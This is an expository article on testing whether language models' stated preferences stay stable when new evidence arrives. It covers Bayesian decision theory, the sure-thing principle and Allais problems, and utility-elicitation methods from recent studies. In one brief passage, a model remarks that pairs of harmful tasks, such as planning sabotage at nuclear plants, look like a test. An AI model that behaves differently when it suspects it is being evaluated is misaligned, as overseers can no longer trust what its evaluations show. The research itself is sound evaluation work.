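# Testing Whether Language Models' Stated Preferences Stay Stable Under New Information

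## What should and should not change when new evidence arrives

A large language model writes text piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. When researchers give a model a choice (a sure sum of money or a lottery ticket, a new job or the old one), the option it picks is its stated preference. Repeating the choice many times gives a choice probability, which is how often the model picks each option. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026), for instance, varies the size of a sure sum and the odds of a gamble and records how often a model takes the gamble.

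A model may switch to the other option after reading new text simply because its answers are sampled randomly. The text's tone or length may also have influenced the answer without adding relevant information. But if the text did contain relevant information, switching could be the sensible response and keeping the old answer a mistake.

To judge such a change, a tester needs a standard for how a rational chooser responds to evidence. The usual one in economics is Bayesian rationality. Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* describes a rational agent as one who maximizes her subjective expected utility and revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule. Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires maximizing subjective expected utility, and the dispute affects what a test can show. This section presents the standard first because it gives definite numbers to argue about.

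### Outcomes, beliefs and expected utility

An outcome is a description of how the world could be, which an agent can prefer to another. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) sets a stricter standard, under which a final outcome describes everything the agent cares about. A state is a way things might be that the agent does not control, such as rain or no rain, and an option and a state together determine the outcome. A gamble, or lottery, is an option that yields different outcomes with given or inferred probabilities.

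Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. A belief is the probability an agent gives to a claim. For a language model, "belief" here means only the probability that the model states or that a tester infers from its answers and choices. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in this loose sense and leaves open whether models hold beliefs as people do.

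The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Which option has the highest expected utility can depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If being dry with free hands has a utility of 10, being dry with an umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes a choice, so the zero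 and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

In his classic *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) insisted that we should, at least in principle, determine what a person prefers from their decisions between acts rather than from their answers to introspective questions. A language model's stated preference falls between the two, because the model picks an option but its choice usually has no consequences.

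Learning enters through conditionalization, which means replacing the old probability of each state with its probability given the evidence. Bayes' theorem supplies the new number. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Savage reads P(H | E) as the probability a person would give to H after observing E. When evidence arrives, he says, the available acts are the same as before, and the person works out the expected utility of each one again, given what has been learned:

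EU(a | E) = Σₛ P(s | E) × U(a, s).

Here, a is an option, the sum runs over the states s, and U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome of choosing a in state s. The evidence E appears only in the probability, and nearly everything below follows from this.

### A treatment that may or may not work

Option R pays 100 if a medical treatment works and nothing if it does not. Option S pays 50 either way. The agent starts by believing that the treatment works with probability 0.40. If utility equals the amount paid, R has an expected utility of 40 and S has a utility of 50, so the agent should pick S.

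The agent starts with a 0.40 probability that the treatment works. It expects a favourable trial report with probability 0.6 if the treatment works and 0.2 if it does not, so the probability of seeing the report is 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.36. If the report arrives, the probability that the treatment works rises to 0.24 / 0.36, or about 0.667. If no report arrives, that is also evidence, and the probability falls to 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25.

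| | Before | Favourable report | No favourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this case | | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Belief that the treatment works | 0.40 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| Expected utility of R | 40 | 66.7 | 25 |
| Expected utility of S | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Better option | S | R | S |

Strictly speaking, the evidence here is that the agent *sees* a favourable report. An agent who suspects the report is invented should have likelihoods that are closer together and should end up below 0.667. A tester who pastes an invented report into a prompt therefore cannot assume that the model should fully believe it.

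### Three predictions

The utilities of fully described outcomes should not change when new evidence arrives. Receiving 100 is worth 100 in every column of the table. Savage makes this a postulate, P3, under which learning that an event has occurred cannot create or reverse a preference among consequences. It can reduce a preference to indifference only if the agent had regarded the event as virtually impossible. Because the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, a tester who estimates a model's utilities before and after it reads a text has to put both sets on a common scale before concluding that any utility changed.

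New evidence should change choices between gambles only by changing the agent's beliefs. R is a better choice than S exactly when the belief exceeds 0.50, so a weak report that raises the belief from 0.40 to 0.48 should change no choices, even if the report is relevant. Two different reports that both leave the belief at 0.667 should lead to the same choice. If a text leaves the belief at 0.40 but the agent switches to R anyway, something other than evidence about the treatment caused the switch.

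The last prediction concerns averages. Before the report arrives, the agent can work out what it will come to believe in each case, and those future beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one:

0.36 × 0.667 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.40.

Before seeing any piece of evidence, an agent's expected future confidence in a claim should equal its current confidence. This follows from the rule that the probability of a claim equals the sum of its probabilities in each possible case, each multiplied by the probability of that case. Statisticians call this equality between current and expected future confidence the martingale property. An agent that expects to be more confident tomorrow therefore has a reason to be more confident now. He et al. state the property as the requirement that the expected change in belief be zero, given any starting belief, and they report widespread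 violations among language models.

The expected utility of a fixed option follows the same rule, because it is a weighted sum of probabilities and the weights don't change. For R, the average is 0.36 × 66.7 + 0.64 × 25 = 40, which is its starting value. For S, it is trivially 50.

The weights in the average are the agent's own probabilities for the possible reports, so a tester who shows favourable reports every time will see an average belief of 0.667 even though the agent has done nothing wrong. The averaging condition alone is also weaker than Bayes' theorem, although He and colleagues, citing work by Molavi, call the property the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality. An agent that ignores all evidence satisfies the condition, and so can one that updates in the wrong direction. For example, if the belief fell to 0.24 after a favourable report and rose to 0.49 without one, the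 average would still be 0.36 × 0.24 + 0.64 × 0.49 = 0.40. A test therefore has to check the direction and size of each update as well as the average.

### Why choice frequencies need not average back

The same test does not work for choices, because a model's picks can shift predictably once it gets information even if its preferences haven't drifted. In the treatment example, the agent picks R 0% of the time before the report. Afterwards it picks R whenever the report is favourable, which happens 36% of the time. This rise is predictable in advance, though the agent's preferences stay the same.

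The shift can also go the other way. If S yields 30 instead of 50, the agent starts by picking R every time, since 40 is more than 30, and ends up picking it only in the 36% of cases where the report is good. The same beliefs, evidence and utilities have produced a predictable fall of 64 percentage points.

Savage gives a richer example, in which a shopper must decide how many pounds of grapes to buy without being sure of their quality. Without more information, the best purchase is one pound. If the shopper first makes one of five possible observations, for example by tasting a few grapes, the best purchase becomes zero, one, one, two or three pounds, depending on the observation. Given Savage's probabilities for the five observations, the shopper will now buy one pound only 46% of the time instead of always, even though their taste for buying one pound of these grapes is no weaker than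 before.

A choice depends on which side of a threshold the expected utilities fall, so the average choice probability after new evidence can differ from the probability before it, even when the average expected utilities stay the same. This can still happen when noise softens the threshold. Tak and colleagues model the probability of picking a gamble as a logistic function of its advantage in expected value, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. With an arbitrary slope of 0.1 per unit, the original version of the example gives a choice probability for R of 0.27 before the report, 0.84 after a favourable one and 0.08 without one. The weighted average afterwards is 0.35, a rise of eight points that does not indicate an error.

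The value of the option chosen does improve on average. An agent who can wait for the report expects 0.36 × 66.7 + 0.64 × 50 = 56, against 50 without it. Savage proves that free information never lowers this expected value, because the agent can always ignore it. He admits an exception, the sick person who would rather not learn that death is near, but suggests that such information only seems free. A predictable shift in choices often just shows that an agent is using new information.

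### The sure-thing principle

Rationality still rules out some patterns of choice across different states of information. Savage introduces the rule with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the outcome of the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. He should therefore buy without waiting for the result.

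Under the sure-thing principle, if a person would not prefer option f to option g knowing that an event happened, and would not prefer f to g knowing that it did not, then they do not prefer f to g when they don't know whether it happened. If, in addition, they would definitely prefer g in one of the two cases, and do not consider that case virtually impossible, then they must definitely prefer g overall. Savage knew of no other principle of decision that people accept so readily, apart from the assumption that preferences form a consistent ordering.

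For expected utility maximizers, the principle follows from the averaging shown above. If S pays 20, R beats S both after a favourable report (66.7 against 20) and without one (25 against 20). R's starting value is an average of 66.7 and 25, so it must also exceed 20. An agent that picks R in both informed conditions but S when uninformed violates the principle, whatever it believes about the report. For a noisy chooser, the corresponding check is whether the uninformed choice probability lies between the two informed ones, as 0.27 lies between 0.08 and 0.84. This check assumes that the noise works the same way with and without the report.

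People seem to violate the sure-thing principle. The psychologists Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine they had just played a gamble with even chances of winning $200 or losing $100, and offered them a second round. *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence* (Mukhopadhyay, Nagaraj and Roy, 2017) reports that 69% accepted when told they had won the first round and 59% when told they had lost, but only 36% when they weren't told the result. Mukhopadhyay, Nagaraj and Roy repeated the experiment with 101 students in Bengaluru and got 76%, 58% and 55%, a much weaker pattern, though only 31 students were in the group that wasn't told the result.

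A second experiment by the same pair used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, report that participants in this experiment defected on 97% of trials when told the opponent had defected, 84% when told the opponent had cooperated, and 63% when told nothing.

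Nasu and Maruyama show that these figures need not violate the laws of probability. Many researchers have argued that they do, because the uninformed rate of 63% is not a weighted average of the two informed rates. These researchers assume that every uninformed participant is certain of the opponent's move. If some participants are unsure and have their own defection rates, ordinary probability can accommodate any three rates strictly between zero and one.

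That keeps the results consistent with probability theory, but it does not excuse the participants, because the sure-thing principle is about what someone who is unsure ought to do. A fairer test is to calculate the lowest rate of defection the principle allows. If people have settled responses to each condition, rates of 97% and 84% mean that at least 81% of the choices would be to defect under either message, and the principle requires all of those to remain defections when there is no message. The observed rate of 63% is below that minimum. For the two-stage gamble, the same calculation gives a minimum of 28%, and the observed rate of 36% is above it. On the gamble's three percentages alone, every student could have obeyed the principle. Showing otherwise requires the same person's answers in all three conditions, which are easier to get from a language model because a tester can put each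 version to it in a fresh conversation.

### When the outcome is not fully described

The prediction that utilities stay fixed applies to fully described outcomes, and hardly anything in an ordinary question is fully described. Savage illustrated this difficulty with a person who is going on a picnic and can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. The person prefers the bathing suit, then learns that the picnic will be nowhere near water and prefers the racket. Savage's answer is that buying the bathing suit is an act and owning it is not an outcome. The outcomes are experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a useless new racket while everyone else swims. The news changes which purchase the person prefers, but not their preferences among these outcomes.

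Language models face picnic problems constantly. A model asked to choose between "the city builds a new hospital" and "the city builds a new school" fills in many details that the words leave out. If it then reads that the city already has empty hospital wards and switches to the school, it does so because the hospital option now stands for a different outcome. The same problem arises with money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Bernoulli's example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, which a rich man could sensibly buy for 9,000 ducats but a pauper could not. Evidence that the agent is richer or poorer than it thought changes what a given sum is worth to it, so the report in the treatment example must contain nothing about the agent's wealth.

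Describing the outcomes in more detail is the obvious remedy, but it can cause two problems. First, if the descriptions are too detailed, some comparisons stop making sense. Savage's system needs options that deliver the same outcome in every state, and Luce and Suppes objected that this requires, for example, total bliss for everyone in a world where a meteor has wiped out humanity. Second, a tester, or someone defending a model, can keep adding details after seeing the answers until none counts as inconsistent. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This restriction is philosophically sound, but a tester would still have to decide which differences it is rational to care about. In practice, this means writing down the descriptions, including the details that matter, before seeing any answers.

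### What choices alone cannot reveal

Suppose the agent switches from S to R after the favourable report. The choice shows only that the agent now values R at more than 50, and that value is its belief multiplied by the utility of the prize. The natural explanation is that its belief rose from 0.40 to 0.667, which would be rational learning. But R would have the same value, 66.7, if the belief stayed at 0.40 and the utility of the prize rose from 100 to 166.7, which is the instability that a tester is looking for.

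A tester can isolate the belief by adding choices between R and a ticket that pays the same 100 with a stated chance, adjusting that chance until the agent is indifferent. The utility of 100 cancels out, so the stated chance at the point of indifference equals the belief. Savage's construction of probability uses the same idea, counting one event as more likely than another for an agent if the agent would rather stake a given prize on the first. He proves that anyone whose preferences obey his postulates can be represented by exactly one probability function, along with utilities that are fixed except for their zero and unit.

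The proof assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state, and choices cannot confirm that assumption. Before the report, the agent believes the treatment works with probability 0.40. Suppose a second agent puts that probability at only 0.25, but values any payment at 1.6 times its face value if the treatment works and 0.8 times if it does not. For this second agent, R is worth 0.25 × 160 = 40 and S is worth 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50. The two agents will agree on every gamble of this kind, including the matching ticket, even though their beliefs differ by 15 percentage points.

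In Bolker and Jeffrey's version of the theory, preferences determine even less about beliefs. The same preferences can fit several combinations of probabilities and utilities, and these can disagree about which of two claims is more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fix by Joyce, who adds judgements of the form "this is more likely than that" separately instead of deriving them from preferences. In a test on a language model, this means asking for its beliefs as well as its choices. Stated beliefs have their own problems, but they provide a second source of information, which is useful because choices alone will not always show what the model believes.

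### Must a rational agent maximize expected utility?

A second entry in the same encyclopedia, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Aversion to risk is the most relevant to tests with gambles, and the argument over it goes back to a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

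Savage describes two choices between gambles. In the first, Gamble 1 gives $500,000 for certain, while Gamble 2 gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, Gamble 3 gives an 11% chance of $500,000 and Gamble 4 gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000, with nothing otherwise. Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. No assignment of utilities is consistent with both preferences if people maximize expected utility. The first preference implies that 0.11 × U($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × U($2,500,000) + 0.01 × U($0), and the second implies the reverse.

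Savage himself had these preferences when he first saw the problem. He then rewrote it as a lottery with a hundred tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each situation, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one takes, so they should not affect the choice. The other tickets, 1 to 11, offer the same choice in both situations. Savage concluded that his preference for Gamble 4 had been a mistake and switched to Gamble 3. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is willing to add a radio for $93.85, until he realizes that he would never pay that for a radio if he already owned the car. But Savage also wrote that anyone who still holds both preferences after careful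 thought must give up or modify the principle, and that deduction will seldom settle whether to change the preferences or the principle.

Gustafsson argues deductively from money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. The simplest pump exploits cyclic preferences. If a professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, a dean who charges $20 per swap can trade him from A to C to B and back to A, leaving him $60 poorer. An agent who foresees the whole sequence can avoid this pump, so Gustafsson constructs others that work on agents who look ahead. In all of them, the agent's preferences stay constant. An agent who pays to swap S for R after a good report on R, and pays again to swap back after a retraction, has therefore lost money without being pumped, because it had a reason to change its preference each time.

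Gustafsson extends the method to the Allais preferences, and Savage's tickets show roughly how such an argument works. The agent learns whether its ticket is among the first eleven before it chooses. If it is, the choice in both situations is between $500,000 and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. If the agent would take the $500,000, then in the second situation it can foresee ending up with Gamble 3 although it prefers Gamble 4, so it would pay beforehand to commit itself to Gamble 4. If it would take the chance, it has the same problem in the first situation, so either way it pays for something it could have had for free.

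The argument's weak point is its assumption that the later choice must be the same in both situations. This follows from what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rational choice at a given point depends only on what can still happen from there. A resolute agent, who makes a plan and carries it out regardless, rejects this principle and avoids the money pump, though Gustafsson argues that being resolute has its own problems. It is hard to see a neutral way to settle this, since someone drawn to the Allais preferences cares about the whole gamble, including the outcomes that did not occur.

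Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, defends such people with her own theory, risk-weighted expected utility. A gamble's value is the utility of its worst outcome, which the agent is sure to get at least, plus each further improvement in utility weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that are less than certain get less weight than their probability. Buchak's example is a choice between a dull job with utility 4 and a start-up that might have utility 1, 4, 6 or 7, with an expected utility of 4.01. An expected utility maximizer joins the start-up, but an agent with r(p) = p² values it at only 3.10 and keeps the dull job. Buchak sees nothing irrational in this, and thinks that all the arguments that only expected utility maximizers are rational fail. As Ahmed notes in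 *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, she accepts that maximizing expected utility is enough for rational preference and denies only that it is required.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Risk and Rationality* describes a third option besides abandoning the theory or condemning the preferences, which is to redescribe the choice so that the preferences fit the theory. For example, the regret of having passed up a certain fortune could count as part of the outcome. Buchak rejects this. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, sides with the orthodox theory and argues that it can accommodate every preference that hers can. Redescription makes it harder to test whether the utilities of outcomes stay fixed. If an outcome can include the risk the agent took to get it, those utilities can be made to fit almost any preference, so the prediction that they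 stay fixed rules out little.

In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) takes a more detached view, treating an expected utility analysis as an argument by analogy that compares a real decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. In his view, the analogy may or may not be a good one. It is good for the treatment example, which has stated payoffs and a single uncertain event, but much weaker for a model asked to weigh a hospital against a school.

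Only some of the predictions hold for an agent of Buchak's kind. It still has probabilities and utilities, and if it conditionalizes, its beliefs average back to 0.40 as before, but the values it places on gambles do not average back to where they started. With r(p) = p², R is worth 16 before the report, 44.4 after a favourable one and 6.25 without one, and the weighted average is 20, four more than at the start. This agent should *not* switch to R after the favourable report, since 44.4 is less than 50. Its belief would have to exceed about 0.707 before it should switch.

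If a model reads the favourable report, states a belief of 0.667 and still picks S, it may be failing to act on its beliefs, or it may be cautious. To find out which, a tester can offer it a choice, before any evidence arrives, between 50 for sure and a lottery ticket that pays 100 with a stated chance of 66.7%. A model that takes the ticket but refuses R at the same probability is inconsistent under both Buchak's theory and Savage's.

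## Eliciting baseline preferences over outcomes

To tell whether new evidence has changed a model's preferences, a tester needs to record them before presenting the evidence. This baseline should cover many outcomes, because one comparison cannot show whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. It should also be numerical, because a ranking alone does not show how strongly the model holds each preference. Much recent work follows *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which converted the answers of 23 language models into utilities for 500 outcomes.

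### Asking the questions

The tester first writes the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues use short sentences such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". Each question presents two outcomes, labelled A and B, as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. The model must reply with only "A" or "B", which makes this a forced choice with no option to call the outcomes equal or to decline.

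Sentences like these are far less detailed than the fully described outcomes that the theory assumes. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the value of each outcome depends on background facts that the prompt doesn't specify. For instance, a model that already believes cancer has been cured may place little value on observing that it has been. The researchers noticed little distortion of this kind in practice, but they were not adding evidence between questions. A news report can change the background a model assumes, which brings back Savage's picnic problem. A tester can limit the problem by putting the same short description of the background in every prompt and by including many outcomes unrelated to the evidence.

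Next, the tester asks about each pair in both orders. Some models lean towards whichever option comes first, and swapping the options cancels this lean when the tester adds up the answers. But a model that always replies "A" then gives each outcome half the votes, which looks like indifference. The tester can distinguish this from indifference by keeping separate counts for the two orders, which requires no extra questions.

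Mazeika and colleagues ask each question 20 times, ten in each order, and use the share of answers that pick an option as the probability of choosing it. A tester who can see the model's output probabilities can use them instead of sampling repeatedly. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) takes the probabilities of the two possible answers and rescales them to add up to one.

Asking about every pair soon becomes impractical. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, or about 2.5 million questions at 20 answers per pair. Mazeika and colleagues ask about roughly 2N log₂(N) pairs for N outcomes, or about 9,000 here, and use the answers so far to choose the next pairs, picking those expected to be most informative. This works well for a single baseline, but running the adaptive procedure again after introducing new evidence would select different pairs, so it is safer to save the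 first list and ask about the same pairs again.

### Turning choices into utilities

A random utility model turns the choice probabilities into a number for each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues use a version named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Each answer is treated as if the model had drawn one utility for each outcome and picked the larger. The difference between two independent draws also follows a bell curve, whose mean is the difference of the means and whose variance is the sum of the variances. The probability of choosing x over y is therefore

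P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. Equal means give Φ(0) = 0.5.

For a worked pair, take two of the means that Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Saving 60 humans has a mean utility of 2.36, and saving 60 African elephants has 1.79. Suppose that both variances are 1, the value that *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* assumes for every item. Then

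P(humans over elephants) = Φ((2.36 − 1.79) / √2) = Φ(0.40) ≈ 0.66,

so the model would save the humans about two times in three. If both variances were only 0.1, the same means would give Φ(1.27), or about 0.90. Means alone therefore don't fix the choice probabilities, and a tester who wants to compare a baseline with later answers has to keep the variances too.

A computer fits the means and variances by adjusting them until the predicted choice probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. Zhou and Ackerman define zero on the scale as the average utility in each set of outcomes.

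In a Thurstonian fit, the gap between two outcomes' utilities reflects how reliably the model picks one over the other, which may have little to do with how much more the model values that outcome. A model might always choose $11 over $10, and also always choose $1 million over $10. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a ranking determines utilities only up to transformations that preserve the order. They had to test separately whether the gaps also predict choices between lotteries, as expected utility requires.

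The utility model has two free parameters per outcome, so it can fit a good deal of noise, and a close fit to the answers it was fitted on proves little. The last step is therefore to hold out some pairs, fit the utilities to the rest, and compute the share of held-out pairs in which the language model usually picked the outcome with the higher mean utility. Random guessing would score 50%.

### How well the answers fit together

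Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles like the professor's preferences among his three contracts. They tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models, ranging from very small ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin flip decided each preference.

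GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of held-out choices, against 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Its average confidence, the share of answers that went to the more popular option in each pair, was 90.3%. The random model's was 58.7% rather than 50% because chance rarely splits a small number of answers evenly. When a fair coin is tossed 20 times, for example, the more frequent side comes up about 59% of the time on average. All confidence figures from small samples are somewhat inflated in this way.

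The fit improved with scale, and across the models the accuracy of the fitted utilities had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". The answers are coherent, but that conclusion also depends on what they are connected to, and a ranking can be perfectly coherent without being connected to anything else.

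Newer models have since replaced all of these. In 2026, Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure with seven more recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, but the cost kept them from testing the latest frontier models. They used four sets of 136 to 168 outcomes. Three sets described saving some number of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species, and the fourth consisted of political policies. They held back 5% of the pairs and fitted separate utilities for each model on each set of outcomes. The 28 fits predicted the held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy was 0.889.

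These numbers are a little inflated because many of the comparisons are between options that save different numbers of lives, and choosing 1,000 people over one is easy. The models almost never got this wrong: within a single religion, nationality or species, the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility averaged 0.9998, where 1 means identical rankings. Accuracy was lowest for the policies, which have no numbers to compare, but it was still high at 0.921.

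Zhou and Ackerman also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. The model then gives its most probable answer each time, so asking about a pair in both orders can yield a choice probability of only 0, 0.5 or 1. These values are enough to rank outcomes, but they would be a poor baseline for a test with new evidence, because a fall in the probability from 0.95 to 0.60 would go undetected.

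### Whether one ranking is enough

A single set of utilities can predict most of a model's choices and still misdescribe its preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four areas: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. They used four wordings, presented the items in both orders and gave them random labels. Under the condition they tested, strong stochastic transitivity, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. All seven models violated this condition more often than chance would explain, even within a single wording and order.

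They conclude that no single ranking with random noise can explain the answers. That conclusion is slightly too strong for the model that Mazeika and colleagues use. Strong stochastic transitivity holds if the noise is the same for every outcome, but a Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each outcome can violate it. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with variances of 0.01, 0.01 and 4. The formula then gives x over y almost always, y over z 60% of the time, and x over z only 69% of the time. Because x is preferred to z less often than to y, the test would wrongly rule out a single noisy ranking.

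Actual cycles are harder to explain away. The formula gives x more than half the choices only when x has the higher mean, so no set of means and variances can reproduce a cycle of majority choices. Chawla and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete.

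Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from a mixture of several internally consistent rankings, with one picked at random for each answer. Such mixtures often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models absorb the conflicting values of the many people who wrote their training text. That may be true for the dilemmas, but the effective number was also 4.48 for Qwen 2.5 14B on atomic half-lives, where conflicting values would not explain disagreement. Some of the extra rankings could be different ways of guessing.

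If the mixture account is right, a text given as evidence could change the fitted utilities by making one of the rankings more likely to produce the answer, even if every ranking stayed the same. It would then be hard to say whether the preferences had changed.

### Choosing the form of the question

A forced choice produces a preference even when the model has none. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared it with a format that also allows "Equal Preference" and "Depends". They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. When these neutral answers were available, models chose them in between 48.2% and 100% of comparisons, which left some models with no preferences to rank.

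They also presented the models with 3,000 dilemmas in which an action that serves one value competes with an action that serves another. They call the choices in these dilemmas revealed preferences, borrowing the economists' term for preferences inferred from what people do. The word is generous here, since the model is still answering a question about an imaginary situation. Mahajan and colleagues then measured the rank correlation between each model's stated and revealed orderings of the 16 values, under three combinations of formats:

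| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Agreement between the two orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for LLaMA-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for LLaMA-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same model can look inconsistent or fairly consistent depending on which answers the tester permits. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise in the middle row to the loss of weak comparisons, since they drop neutral answers before ranking and keep only the preferences a model states when it could have stayed neutral. The collapse in the bottom row is mostly due to a lack of data, because once a model answers "Depends" to nearly every dilemma, its few remaining choices rank the values almost at random. With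 only 16 values, two unrelated orderings would often show a correlation of 0.25 in either direction, so the figure for any one model deserves little weight.

A reasonable compromise is to collect forced choices for the utility model, then ask about the same pairs again with neutral answers allowed. The second pass shows which preferences appeared only because the model had to choose. "Depends" may also be the right answer when the description of an outcome leaves out something important, as in Savage's picnic example, and the tester should then rewrite the description.

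The reply format can also affect how strong a preference appears. In a small experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs drawn from twelve tasks, including writing a poem, designing a water filter, planning sabotage at nuclear plants and doing nothing. The models replied either in free text, which a second model sorted, or in a structured format that forced a selection. With "do nothing" set to zero, both models rated the same tasks above zero in both formats, and the same tasks below it. The sizes of the ratings often differed between formats, sometimes by more than the statistical uncertainty.

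Part of this difference is a measurement artifact. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, which left little data on those tasks. The scale of the ratings also depends on how consistent the answers are, so a format that makes a model more decisive spreads its ratings further apart even if its preferences haven't changed. A study should therefore use the same format before and after presenting the evidence. Free text does sometimes reveal information that a forced choice would miss, such as Haiku's occasional remarks that a pair of harmful tasks looked like a test.

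The other big decision is whether to ask in the abstract or in a concrete situation. The correlations above suggest that answers to abstract questions don't reliably predict choices in dilemmas. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for strategic games, in which each player's payoff depends on the other's moves. Preferences estimated from direct questions gave more weight to the partner's payoff and to the environment than preferences estimated from the models' play. In both settings, the models put almost no weight on inequality.

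Reminding a model of its own values does not reliably close such gaps. Mahajan and colleagues placed each model's stated ranking in the instructions at the start of the conversation and repeated the dilemmas. A few models moved closer to their stated ranking, but many moved further away, including every Claude model. A stability test should therefore take its baseline from the same kind of situation as its later questions, so abstract comparisons cannot serve as the baseline for a choice in a detailed story.

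### What a stable stated preference is evidence of

If a model passes all these checks, with few cycles, accurate predictions and the same ranking in every format, its utilities could describe what it is trying to bring about, or merely summarise how it answers questions of a certain kind. Mazeika and colleagues lean towards the first interpretation and offer two further pieces of evidence for it. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and found that more capable models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility. They also trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict the utilities from a model's internal activity. The probes worked poorly on small models but nearly as well as the fitted utilities on large ones.

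Both findings make it less likely that the rankings are an artifact of the A-or-B format, but neither involves the model acting to get an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman set out to test whether models do this.

Each model received a writing task framed as a competition: an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical incident or a translation from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes. If the utilities worked as incentives, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have won more often.

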